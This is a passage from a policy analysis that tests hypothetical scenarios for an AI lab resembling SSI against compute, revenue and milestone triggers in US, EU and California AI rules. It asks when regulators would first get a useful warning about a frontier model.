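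Congress could fix this by removing the revenue test for large developers and keeping the spending test. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that a company without revenue posed a catastrophic risk, officials couldn't make this change themselves, because they could only raise the money and compute thresholds.

### If a new method needs less than 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose the laboratory discovers a much more efficient method, and its only large run uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On the same chips, the run takes less than three days and costs about $11 million. Sutskever gave two examples in the Patel interview that make this case worth taking seriously. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, needed two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment.

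No compute trigger in the table, including the EU's, applies to the company. It isn't a "frontier developer" under the FRONTIER Act, so it has no incident duty and the Commerce Secretary can't issue it an emergency order. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't apply either.

Regular examinations would give the earliest useful warning, provided the law chose companies by their spending. The laboratory's spending passes $1 billion after a year, so examiners could have been visiting for at least a year before the run. They might see the new method working in small experiments. Nvidia's investment in SSI suggests that outsiders can learn something from such early research, since Nvidia examined the work before supplying computers to scale it up. But Nvidia had money at stake and experts who knew what to look for, whereas government examiners might miss the importance of an odd result on a small model.

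The method could also make the tests misleading. Sutskever describes a possible superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first but learns any job quickly. A standard test on the model's first day would mostly measure what it hadn't learned yet. Testers would have to give it training materials and time, then measure how fast it picked up a dangerous skill. They would also need to retest it often, because it would keep changing as staff used it.

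A model that kept learning might eventually cross a compute threshold. If its weight updates used 10^22 FLOP a day, this one would pass 10^25 after 200 days. By then, staff could have been relying on it for more than six months.

### If the laboratory has published no milestones

In this version the laboratory trains the original 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, but it has never said which abilities would worry it or what it would do about them. SSI appears to be in this position. It promises that safety will "always" remain ahead of capabilities, but without a published measure of either, nobody can tell whether it is keeping the promise.

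A law that required companies to report against their own milestones would produce no reports from a laboratory that had set none, and the laboratory would break no rule by not reporting. The notice of planned compute gives the earliest useful warning because it arrives 46 days before training. Officials could use that time to give the laboratory a standard set of milestones and ask it to choose tests for each. They could then treat a milestone as reached if the laboratory had no good evidence that it had not been reached.

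The compute notice is useful here even though it contains no information about danger. If officials first heard of the model when staff began using it, they would have to argue about definitions while it was already in use. If milestones were set before day 0, both sides could already have agreed how to interpret the result of the first thorough checkpoint test.

### If only the final system is launched

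SSI's stated plan is closest to this third version. Suppose the laboratory trains three models a year apart, on the same timetable, and staff use each one to help build the next. It launches only the third, in the United States and the EU, 190 days after that model's training begins.

The EU duty now applies because the company is training the third model to sell it. The Commission receives the notice 236 days before launch. The notice covers only the third model, unless the company had also hoped to launch the earlier ones. A laboratory that would launch whichever model turned out to be good enough is arguably training all of them for the market, though that would be hard to prove.

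First internal use of the second model gives the earliest useful warning, 450 days before launch and nearly seven months before the EU notice about the third model. A compute notice for the second model would come earlier, but would show only the model's size. Officials most need to know that the model has started helping to build its successor, and how much of that work humans still check. If they waited for the third model, they would be testing the product of research they had never seen.

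The executive order's 30-day period could also finally apply, if the company took part. Sutskever expects a gradual release, so a few partners would plausibly get the system before the public. The government would then get access up to 30 days before those partners, long after the company had finished most of its important internal work.

Revenue-based duties would arrive even later. Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been law for several years and the new product earns $20 million a month. Revenue passes $50 million in the third month, and the company becomes a large developer on the first day of the next month. It then has 90 days to register and publish a safety framework, so the public could first read the framework about six months after launch. The product would earn $240 million a year, less than half the threshold for a large developer under California's law, so the company would still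 not have to send the state any summaries of internal risk.
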